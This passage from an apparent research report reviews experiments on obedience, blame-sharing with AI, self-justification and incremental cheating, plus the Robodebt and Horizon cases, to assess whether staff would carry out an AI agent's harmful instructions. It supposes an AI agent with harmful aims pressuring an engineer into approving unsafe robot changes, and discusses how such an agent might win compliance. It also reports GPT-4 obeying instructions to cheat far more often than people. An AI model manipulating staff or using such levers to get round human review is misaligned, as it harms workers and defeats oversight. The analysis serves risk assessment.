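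Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to people and to language models. The models are now old, so the human results are more useful here. In the die task, 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. When told to cheat fully, they fully complied 42% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, people fully complied 26% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.

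In the tax task, 35% of the people instructed to hide all the income declared all of it, 39% declared part and 26% declared none. Although three-quarters did not fully comply, only the 35% who declared everything refused outright. Nearly two-thirds cheated to some degree, even though every dollar they hid reduced a donation to the Red Cross. The model also declared all the income 35% of the time, but it rarely declared only part.

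Partial compliance is probably common at work, because it lets people feel that they have resisted. The engineer might agree to let the robots' arms move near people at half speed, and think she had won a concession. A company that counted only outright approvals of the original change would miss cases like this.

The experiments are probably better evidence about dishonesty than about obedience. The instructions came from strangers online who had no authority over the agents, and the bonuses were small. An AI agent that speaks for an employer could put much more pressure on staff. But people who will cheat on a tax report may still refuse to injure somebody.

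### Do people blame the machine?

Two recent studies suggest that whether staff blame an AI system when a shared decision goes wrong depends on how much choice they had.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, such as bad weather, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The right action was available in the first nine emergencies, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

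Participants with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt they had done less to cause it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ, so people could lose most of their options without feeling less responsible, as long as they still had a real choice. The evidence on blaming the AI is less clear. The abstract reports no change in how responsible participants considered it, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

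The single-action screen is most like the engineer's, since she too can only approve or reject what the machine proposes. Participants in that group rejected the proposal in only 22 of about 700 decisions. They had little reason to reject it, because the AI was nearly always right and rejecting its proposal did nothing to save the drone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether people would reject a harmful proposal.

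In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. About 1,800 people across four studies read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. In some versions, they imagined being that employee. In the story, an audit then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not show which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale of 0 to 100.

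Participants gave the employee between 7 and 14 points more when the partner was an AI system. This happened whether they judged themselves or somebody else, and for both a filing error and falsified financial information. In one study, the shift was partly because participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues found no sign that it depended on how much of a mind people thought the AI had, or on whether working with it threatened their self-worth.

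In the first study, people took more responsibility when they worked with an AI system (48 points) than when they worked with a colleague (41 points), but on average they still assigned slightly more than half to the partner. Because any point taken from one member went to the other, the scale could measure how people divide responsibility, but not whether everyone feels less of it, which diffusion of responsibility predicts. Faas and colleagues asked about each party separately, so their study could detect an overall drop.

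The two sets of results are compatible. An employee who has real discretion may accept more responsibility beside an AI system than beside a colleague, because the AI seems to be only following its instructions. If the system leaves her only one option, she may feel that she was following instructions herself. But the bank studies were not preregistered, and their participants only imagined the job. A loan officer facing dismissal might place more of the responsibility on the AI system.

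### From feeling responsible to refusing

How responsible people feel, how much others blame them and how they actually behave are separate things, and the evidence for some links between them is stronger than for others. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that being an intermediary makes people feel less responsible and can make them obey more. They do not show that people obey more because they feel less responsible.

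The best evidence for that link is a correlation in the 2022 experiments. Commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks (r = −0.39), and felt responsibility statistically accounted for about 15% of the variation in the number of shocks. Caspar and colleagues also found fewer shocks among people whose time estimates implied a stronger sense of agency. Le and Caspar's later study of real shocks also linked refusal to felt responsibility. But participants in the 2022 experiments rated their responsibility after giving their orders, when those who had ordered many shocks had more reason to play it down than those who had ordered few.

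In one study, commanders in the robot condition rated themselves as more responsible but ordered no fewer shocks, which is a reason not to assume that feeling responsible drives behaviour. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would tell some intermediaries in advance that they alone would answer for each shock, and then count how many refused.

Blame from others may have a stronger effect than the private feeling of responsibility. Free agents gave more shocks when the victim could not tell who had decided, and in Xu and colleagues' workplace experiment, people complied more when their supervisor's evaluation recorded what they did. These results suggest that a record of decisions might make the engineer more careful if the victims or an outside inspector can read it, but more compliant if only the AI agent reads it.

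Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that organisations create such gaps in responsibility through their own design decisions. They use the term "ethics sink" for a structure in which responsibility disappears between an AI system and an institution. Their remedy includes clear lines of human accountability and requires that staff be able to check whether the AI system is working correctly. Their argument concerns public administration, and they did not test it on staff.

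The two requirements depend on each other. Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer with no meaningful choice can become a scapegoat. If the company puts the engineer's name on every approval, it also has to give her the time and equipment to test the change, and a "reject" button that stops it.

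## Justifying harm after taking part

If the self-justification account is right, an engineer who has excused one slightly unsafe change to the factory robots would approve the next more easily, so an AI agent would have to overcome her scruples only once. Some experiments show people going further the second time, at least with small wrongs, but there is much less evidence that they do so because they justified the first.

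### A dollar for a lie

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their actions clash with their beliefs. Since they can't undo an act, the easiest way to reduce the discomfort may be to change the belief. For example, a man who praised his boss's speech but thought it was terrible may later decide that it had some good jokes.

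Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the idea on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant could not come, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who secretly worked for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid asked the students how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5.

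Students in a control group, who told no lie, gave an average rating of −0.45. The average was −0.05 among those paid $20 to lie and +1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to lie but $1 was not, and that the students paid $1 therefore persuaded themselves that what they had said was close to the truth.

In the theory, the strength of dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what the person did and C is the total weight of those that fit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowing the tasks were dull has a weight of 6. If being paid $1 has a weight of 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If being paid $20 has a weight of 6, the ratio is 6/12, or 0.5, and the person has less discomfort to remove.

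Pressure just strong enough to make staff comply should therefore change their minds more than heavy pressure does. An engineer who approved a change because the agent asked politely would have more need to believe the change was safe than one who approved it to keep her job.

The result depends on only 20 students per group, after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 others. Five had been suspicious. The other six had resisted in some way: three refused the money, two told the woman the truth, and one demanded her phone number so that he could call and explain. Four of these six were in the $1 group. They were probably the least likely to talk themselves into liking the tasks, so leaving them out may have raised that group's average rating. If these four had rated the tasks as the control group did, the average would have been 1.05 instead of 1.35.

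### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

Later researchers usually varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write an essay supporting something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They reminded some students that they were free to decline (high choice) and told the others to begin (low choice). The theory predicts that high-choice students, who cannot blame the experimenter, will move further towards the view they defended.

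Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had 10 students per group and found a very large difference of 2.4 standard deviations. They added a group that wrote about a neutral topic. Most students had given their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week earlier. The main analysis covered 3,822 students, and the table shows their average ratings on scales from 1 to 9. The last column covers only those who had given an earlier opinion.

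| Group | Felt free to decline | Support for the policy afterwards | Change since the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The difference in support between the high-choice and low-choice groups was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The interval excludes the small effect of 0.20 that Vaidis and colleagues designed the study to detect.

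Writing the essay affected students' attitudes whether or not they felt free to decline. High-choice students who argued for the policy were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it afterwards than those who wrote about a neutral topic. This is about half a point on the nine-point scale, and on average they still clearly opposed the policy.

Critics replied that the low-choice students did not feel especially constrained, since they rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept this as a reason for caution. But they found nine earlier studies in which low-choice participants felt even freer, and researchers had still taken those results as support for the theory. They also point out that almost all the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 40 people per group, and many had about 10.

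It is less clear why writing the essay changed opinions. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those with a neutral topic, as the theory predicts. But among the high-choice students, those who felt most uncomfortable favoured the policy least afterwards. If students had changed their opinions to escape discomfort, one would expect the reverse, although those with strong views may have felt worse and changed their opinions less. The students may also have persuaded themselves just by thinking up arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith themselves mention earlier studies in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who heard it or read out a prepared one.

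The new results remove the best-known reason to think that people justify an act more when they felt free to refuse it. That leaves little basis for thinking that a polite AI agent would win more lasting cooperation than a bossy one. But Vaidis and colleagues did not repeat the payment experiment, and no student in their study hurt anybody. Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed procedure does not disprove the whole theory.

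The remaining effect may still matter at the factory if the engineer has to write a safety case for each change she approves. Writing arguments for a change could make her slightly more favourable to it, probably more than reading the agent's arguments would. A company could reduce this risk by also asking her to write the best reasons against the change.

The exclusions in the 2024 study are more encouraging. Among students asked to argue against their own view, 11% of the high-choice group refused or did not follow the instructions, compared with 6% of the low-choice group. With more than 1,300 students in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A plain reminder that they could say no seems to have made students more likely to resist, though it had no effect on the opinions of those who wrote.

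### Eight ways to excuse an act

Another psychologist, Albert Bandura, identified eight ways people use such justifications to avoid condemning themselves, which he called moral disengagement. The examples below are things an employee at the factory might say about an AI agent's request to keep the robots' arms moving near people.

| Mechanism | What an employee might say |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Hospitals are waiting for these parts, so the agent is right to speed things up." |
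| Euphemistic labelling | "The agent only wants a clearance adjustment." |
| Advantageous comparison | "The forklifts are far worse than anything the agent has asked for." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "The agent told me to, and management put it in charge." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Six of us and an automated test passed the agent's change." |
| Distortion of consequences | "The agent's change might bruise someone, at most." |
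| Dehumanisation | "The agent's change only affects the temps." |
| Attribution of blame | "If people ignore the agent's warning lights, that's their own fault." |

Several of these justifications would come easily to someone who works under an AI agent. The agent writes the description of the change, so the engineer can repeat a bland phrase she did not have to invent. She can also hold the agent, or whoever installed it, responsible.

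Researchers often measure moral disengagement as a trait, by asking people how far they agree with general excuses for wrongdoing. Others ask about excuses specific to one situation. David Welsh and colleagues did this in an experiment that paid people more for reporting that one side of a screen had more dots, whether or not it did. One excuse they asked about was that nobody should be held responsible for a wrong choice when the dots vanished so quickly.

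Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* and found more workplace misconduct among people who are more prone to moral disengagement. Measuring disengagement improved predictions based on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so it captures more than an unpleasant personality. Disengagement was strongly related to abusive supervision and office politics, while ethical leadership and fair treatment were relatively weak deterrents. This suggests that a company cannot rely on its managers' good example to stop staff from making excuses.

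These are only correlations, so they don't show whether excuses lead to misconduct or result from it. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that the more people morally disengaged, the less guilt they expected to feel, but the more guilt and shame they felt after misconduct. Bandura's theory easily explains the first finding. The second suggests that excuses often fail, or that people make them because they already feel guilty.

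Some evidence shows that people can justify harm before they take part in it. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Webber (2014) made insects seem more or less human to participants, then asked them to kill some. People killed more of the insects that seemed less human and felt less guilty, partly because they found the killing easier to justify. An engineer who already thought of temporary workers as disposable might therefore approve a change that endangered them without having done anything wrong before.

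The best evidence that misconduct and moral disengagement (making excuses for one's conduct) reinforce each other comes from *Withstanding moral disengagement* (Fida, Paciello and colleagues, 2023), which tracked both at work over time. Employees who had misbehaved were more likely to disengage later, and those who disengaged were more likely to misbehave again. Employees who were confident that they could question their own past conduct were less likely to start making excuses, and those confident in their self-control were less likely to act on them. Among employees with both kinds of confidence, earlier misconduct did not lead to more. The order of events fits the self-justification account, but the researchers did not assign anyone to misbehave, so something else, such as a bad manager, could have caused both the misconduct and the excuses.

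People's later accounts, such as officials' explanations of their part in Australia's Robodebt scheme, cannot establish which came first either. People also don't always push responsibility away. Neuroscience News describes two experiments in which an experimenter told people to shred insects in a doctored coffee grinder. In the second, those who complied reported more agency and responsibility after they had apparently killed the insects, whereas displacement of responsibility would predict less of both.

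### Woodlice in a fake grinder

If taking part in harm makes further harm easier, people should do more harm the second time than the first. In 2007 the psychologist Andy Martens and colleagues tested this with a similar fake grinder that did not hurt the insects. *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that participants who had to kill more insects in the first phase tended to kill more by choice in the second, but only if they thought the killing was real. A caption in a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?*, states that people who first killed five insects "justified their aggression by killing even more later". The experiment showed that they killed more, but the claim that they did so to justify their earlier killing is an inference.

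Jarrett also describes a follow-up by Martens and Spee Kosloff with 50 students. Each student had two 12-second turns to feed woodlice into the machine. Those who believed they were killing them put in an average of 4.6 in the first turn and 5.4 in the second. Students who knew it was a simulation put in about 5.5 both times, so practice does not explain the increase.

The increase was less than one woodlouse, and it only brought participants who believed they were killing up to the rate of those who knew they were not. Fading hesitation seems to explain this at least as well as a growing conviction that the killing was right. Martens and Kosloff suggest that both justification and desensitisation played a part.

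### Small steps and large bribes

In 2015 Welsh and colleagues tested whether small steps, like those on Milgram's shock generator, lead people into greater dishonesty. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved mathematics problems in three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could take $0.25 for each correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group could take nothing until the third round, and a third could take $2.50 per correct answer in every round. Hidden codes on the worksheets showed who had cheated.

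Students whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. The small first step seems to have mattered, since the students who could take $2.50 throughout had the same chance to learn in the early rounds that nobody was checking. However, the groups had only about 24 people each.

Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalyzed data from two other experiments by Welsh's team, which used the dots task. They classed people as continuous cheaters if they gave the better-paid answer every time through at least the last tenth of the trials on which honesty cost money. In the first experiment, with 92 people, 26.1% became continuous cheaters when opportunities to cheat grew gradually, compared with 6.5% when they came all at once. The second experiment, with 207 people, showed the same pattern. This supports Welsh's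 conclusion but is not an independent replication, because the data came from Welsh's team.

Reeck and Ariely also report that moral disengagement helped to explain the difference between the two groups. This is hard to accept as evidence that excuses caused the cheating, because Welsh's team asked about excuses in a break just before the final trials, and every continuous cheater had started cheating continuously before then. Their answers could just as well have been justifications for what they were already doing.

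Reeck and Ariely's own experiments raise a bigger problem for the self-justification account. In one, 22 of 79 people became continuous cheaters. They rated their own conduct as less ethical than the others rated theirs, and they judged a general description of continuous cheating about as harshly as everyone else did. So they had not persuaded themselves that it was fine, though they expected to feel less ashamed than the others if they stole paper from work. In two other experiments, people answered faster once they had begun to cheat continuously. They seem to have stopped thinking about each decision, which they could do without changing their moral beliefs.

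Personal gain also seems to matter. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed a 2016 experiment in which 25 people in a brain scanner advised a partner on how many pennies a jar contained. Of the advisers, 52% became continuous cheaters when exaggerating earned them money at the partner's expense, and 72% did when it earned money for both. Only 8% did when it helped the partner but cost the adviser money. In the original analysis, lies grew over the session while activity fell in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, as if the advisers were getting used to lying. An engineer who gained nothing by approving an AI agent's changes might not go on to approve more harmful ones. One whose bonus depended on output, or who just wanted the requests to stop coming back, would have more reason to.

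Changing what the screen showed reduced continuous cheating in the experiment with 79 people. Half saw a running total of their earnings, and half saw how often they had chosen each side. Continuous cheating was 45.0% in the first group and 10.3% in the second. An approval screen could likewise show the engineer how many of the agent's changes she has approved and how many she has rejected, instead of how far production is ahead of target.

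A single large temptation can lead to worse conduct than a series of small steps. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs describes four experiments on bribery by Nils Köbis and his colleagues. In the first, with 86 students, some could offer a holiday as a bribe straight away, while others could offer a banquet first. Across the four experiments, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do it at once than when they had already committed a minor form of it. The payoffs were the same, so greed for a larger sum cannot explain the difference.

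The two lines of research may differ because they studied different acts. Someone who misreports a few dots can blame a quick glance, and can excuse each further misreport just as easily. Offering an official a holiday is clearly deliberate, and one large bribe takes only one decision. If this is right, small steps would be most dangerous at the factory when each change reduces a safety margin slightly and nobody can name the point at which it became too small. A company that watched only for gradual decline could still miss an engineer who approved one plainly dangerous change after a year of careful work.

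### The next request

If the engineer approves a slightly unsafe change in March and the agent asks for a worse one in May, the experiments give some reason to expect her to approve it more readily than a newcomer would, particularly if she benefits and the second change is only a little worse. But the experiments mostly involved small sums of money, or insects, within a single session. Reeck and Ariely suspect that people would be more likely to treat each temptation separately if the temptations were further apart or of different kinds, so two months might be long enough for her to reconsider.

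There is less reason to expect that she now believes the March change was right. Her opinion of it may have shifted a little if she had to argue for it in writing. She could also have become so used to approving changes that she stopped asking whether each one is acceptable, while still knowing that they are not. An interviewer who asked only about her beliefs would then find nothing wrong, although a record of how long she spent on each review might show that her reviewing had changed.

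None of these experiments had an AI system make the request, which could make people either less willing or more willing to take part again. If the engineer can blame the agent, she has less need to change her mind about what she did, so her standards may be unchanged in May. But she could blame the agent just as easily in May, and might then approve a second time without any new justification.

Her guilt could also hinder the agent. Ogunfowora and colleagues' results suggest that people who make excuses still feel guilt and shame afterwards, and the student who wanted the woman's phone number tried to undo his lie within minutes. An engineer who felt the same way might ask for the March change to be removed before the May request arrived.

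## Officials who enforced a computer's debts: Australia's Robodebt scheme

Unlike the laboratory experiments, Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted for years, and the staff who carried it out could lose their jobs. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used a computer calculation to reclaim welfare payments, often from people who owed nothing. Staff who dealt with these people could see that many of the debts were false. Some told their managers, but there is little sign that many refused to do the work.

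The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge.

### A debt made by averaging

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determine how much they are due. The tax office's figures covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom Holmes had referred to the commission, the scheme divided a person's annual pay by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, asked for evidence that the person had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to provide it got a demand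 for repayment.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and claims no benefits. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (The amounts and the rule are invented.)

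| | Her real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due for the fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this does not help her, because she claimed no benefits then. The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

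She could clear the debt with old payslips, if she still had them. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, which meant some people had to account for wages so old that the tax office no longer expected them to keep the records.

Staff had previously done much of this checking. The older system flagged about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious. The online version, which began in July 2016, could send 20,000 notices a week. A claimant's failure to reply was now enough to produce a debt, so fewer people could have stopped a false one by refusing to take part.

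Estimates of the number of victims vary. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) puts it at 433,000 and reports that the government took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Several people killed themselves while the department was pursuing them for money. The government agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in 2020, and press headlines collected in *Money can't replace people* (2025) report a further A$548.5 million, bringing the total to A$2.4 billion.

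### What front-line staff saw

As a compliance officer in Queensland, Colleen Taylor saw individual cases. In 2016 she told her superiors that the debts were inaccurate and would harm the most vulnerable customers, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King’s Birthday honour*. She raised the matter again in 2017, writing that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", words a minister later quoted in the department's *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. According to The Canberra Times, nobody acted on her warnings and she retired in mid-2017.

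Neilson (2026), in *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*, reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, has sued the Commonwealth over her treatment. Blake says she objected that it was wrong to average incomes when staff knew that casual workers' pay changed from fortnight to fortnight. She alleges that around mid-2016 her team leader told her she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. The Commonwealth denies receiving concerns from her about whether the scheme was lawful.

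If Blake's account is right, none of the three options would have stopped any debts. A transfer would have spared her conscience, but somebody else would have taken over her cases. The options were suited to a personal difficulty with the job, but her objection was a claim about the arithmetic, which a manager could have checked in minutes.

Front-line staff also made anonymous submissions to the royal commission, saying that they had known the debt recovery was illegal, that their bosses had known too, and that they feared repercussions for speaking (Johnson, 2023). Some of this may be hindsight, since the government had by then conceded that averaging was unlawful. But staff did not need to know the law to see that a debt was false, and Taylor's and Blake's objections were mainly about accuracy and fairness.

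People who saw that a debt was false and helped to enforce it were willing intermediaries, since they knew enough to refuse. We can't work out what share of the staff this describes, because the royal commission heard from people it summoned and people who came forward, not from a group who all faced the same choice, as Milgram's 40 volunteers did. Some employees may have handled too few cases to notice a pattern, or believed that false debts would be corrected.

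### Targets and instructions

Senior managers had a reason to keep the number of cases high. Karen Harfield, who ran customer compliance at the department, learned by about September 2016 that it was using averaging on more people than it had intended. The New Daily (2022) reports her evidence that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget required more "interventions", the department's word for cases of this kind. The budget already counted the savings the department had promised, so an officer who stopped to check a debt slowed the work that was meant to produce them.

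Blake told the royal commission that she and her colleagues had instructions to get the job done, with "no care on correctness". GetUp's campaign page *Whistleblower* reports an anonymous employee's claim that managers were directing staff to ignore the computer's errors and not to help customers who had appealed. GetUp wanted the scheme scrapped, so its page is weaker evidence than testimony at a hearing, although it reports that The Guardian had verified the account.

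Such instructions would stop an officer from using what she knew. She might see from a file that a man had been out of work in March, but if she had to wait for him to prove it, she could follow every rule and still send him a false bill.

### How lawyers and managers explained their part

People inside the government knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Holmes found that the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

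Anne Pulford, a lawyer in that department, agreed at a hearing that when draft advice was unfavourable, officials left it as a draft. Officials can easily treat advice in draft as advice not yet given. The royal commission recommended that within three months of receiving draft advice, officials either have it finalised or record why they have not.

Nathan Williamson, a former deputy secretary, was more definite. His colleague Allyson Essex testified that when she told him about external advice that the scheme was unlawful, he replied that it was clearly legal. In the same reply, he offered to look again if the advice was robust, according to InDaily Queensland's *Key robodebt defender set to face royal commission* (2023). His response might have reflected stubbornness or ordinary confidence in what other lawyers had told him.

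A questioner suggested to Roser, a former general counsel, that a customer's word, sworn or not, would have had no chance against the computer program. Roser assumed this was so but pointed out that he had not worked in the relevant department, according to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023). Holmes was incredulous that officials had nonetheless accepted an affidavit from the solicitor of one woman who went to court. The affidavit was hearsay, so it was weaker evidence than a customer's own telephone call.

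Renee Leon, who became head of the Department of Human Services in October 2017, testified that her first briefing raised no problems with the scheme. She also said that she later told the minister, Stuart Robert, that the scheme was unlawful, and he answered that he would "double down" (InDaily, *Minister vowed to ‘double down’ on illegal robodebt*, 2023). Robert has described himself as the minister who worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme. Each had an interest in placing responsibility on the other.

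### Who was held to account

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) covers 16 inquiries into current and former officials. The inquiries found that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct, including Leon and her predecessor, Kathryn Campbell. The penalties included fines and demotions, but nobody lost their job. SBS reports that the inquiries described intimidating senior leaders under whom employees felt unable to raise risks, and managers who gave junior staff unmanageable amounts of work and then deflected accountability.

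The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. An independent inspector found that the commission's head should have stood aside from that decision because of a close association with one of the six. A deputy began an investigation in April 2025, and in March 2026 the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017.

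The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors. It had to prove its findings only on the balance of probabilities, and key admissions that people made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

The deception of the Ombudsman may also have affected ordinary staff. The department had paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed. An officer with doubts could then reasonably think that an outside expert had investigated those doubts, which was a better reason to continue than any of Milgram's participants had.

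### Obedience, shared responsibility or self-justification?

Much of the front-line evidence resembles obedience. People objected, were told to get on with the work, and usually did. But the authority they obeyed was human. By Blake's account, her team leader told her that this was her job, not that the computer must be right. Holmes's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the lengths to which public servants higher up had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

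Haslam and Reicher's theory of engaged followership may fit the senior officials better than the front line. Morrison had given them a cause to believe in when he promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The New Daily (2024) quoted a verdict that officials lost their objectivity in pursuit of an operational goal. Taylor, by contrast, wrote about "our customers", and the theory predicts that someone who identifies with the victims will resist. But one phrase from one email is weak evidence, and officials can pursue a budget target without believing in it.

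Responsibility was divided, so almost everyone could blame somebody else. One department made policy and another carried it out. The Goulburn Post reports Holmes's finding that a "chasm" had opened between them, with confusion over which was responsible for what. The computer calculated the debt, and the claimant had to disprove it. Ministers relied on officials' advice, some of it misleading.

That does not prove people enforced debts because they felt less responsible. Most of the statements placing responsibility elsewhere come from witnesses at a public inquiry, who had legal reasons to make them. Taylor's "we" suggests she felt entirely responsible. QOSHE's *I am a robodebt whistleblower* (2025) reproduces an article in which Blake describes her involvement as deeply traumatic. Both women kept working for the agency while the scheme was running, so a strong sense of responsibility made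 them object but did not necessarily make them refuse.

Self-justification is the hardest of the three to establish. Officials called the scheme a "PAYG Clean Up" (PAYG is Australia's system for taxing wages) and later an "Online Compliance Intervention". Both names are good examples of the euphemisms in Bandura's account of moral disengagement, but officials chose them before the harm began, so they can't have chosen them to justify harm they had already done. Williamson's insistence that the scheme was legal is a better example of self-justification, if Essex remembered it correctly.

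Self-justification doesn't explain the clearest misconduct. People who justify an act to themselves come to believe the justification, but the commission found that Withnell and Wilson intended to mislead others. Holmes also found, according to the Goulburn Post, that Robert had publicly cited statistics about the debts' accuracy that he knew could not be right.

Fear of losing their jobs can explain why staff comply without any of these theories. Blake alleges that when she planned to testify, a director warned her that she could lose her job if she was not telling the truth, and that managers checked her work more closely afterwards. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes other public servants who felt silenced, some of whom left. An employee with a mortgage might therefore feel fully responsible for a false debt, think it indefensible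 and still send it. Such staff need protection, and reminding them of their responsibility would only make them more miserable. The royal commission recommended that front-line staff have better ways to give feedback and that senior officials spend some time doing front-line work.

### The Post Office prosecutions

In Britain, the Post Office used figures from its Horizon accounting software to accuse the people who ran its branches of stealing money that was often not missing. In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted on Horizon evidence and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves. He found that some employees, not all of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was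 always accurate.

In both the Horizon and Robodebt cases, an institution trusted a computer's figure and left the accused to disprove it, often without the records they needed. Investigators could not see Horizon's faults, which were inside the software, but anyone with a calculator and a casual worker's payslips could find the fault in Robodebt. An investigator who believed that a branch manager was a thief was not acting against his own values. Robodebt is therefore better evidence about people who knowingly do harm, while Horizon shows more about misplaced trust in a machine.

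Post Office investigators also questioned many of the accused in person. Milgram's participants obeyed less when the learner was close, but closeness may offer little protection to someone the investigator already thinks is guilty.

### A computer with no aims

Officials designed the calculation, ministers approved it, and managers defended it to staff, the Ombudsman and the public. Nobody at Centrelink was obeying the computer in the way that Milgram's participants obeyed the experimenter. The software had no goals and did not persuade anyone. It could not answer Taylor when she objected, or punish or promote her.

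Robodebt is therefore good evidence that an employer can get staff to enforce a machine's harmful results, but much weaker evidence that a machine could get them to do so against the employer's wishes. An AI agent with harmful aims would need a substitute for the ministers, budget targets and managers that kept the scheme going. The easiest to find might be a manager who assumed that the agent's instructions were company policy and told anyone who objected to follow them.

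## People who have already acted for AI systems

Unlike the Robodebt software, an AI agent can hire people, send them instructions and reply when they object. In 2026 people in San Francisco and Stockholm took jobs from such agents, and thousands applied online for errands that agents may have posted. Most of this work was harmless, so it mainly shows how people treat an agent's instructions when little is at stake. The more alarming cases involve isolated people who had confided in a chatbot, and their circumstances differed greatly from those of staff.

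### Staff under Luna and Mona

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna, in April 2026. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company's launch post said it gave Luna the space to "do whatever it wanted with it". The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that the agent had $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras, and customers order by speaking to it on a telephone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, mentions orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules that no person approved beforehand.

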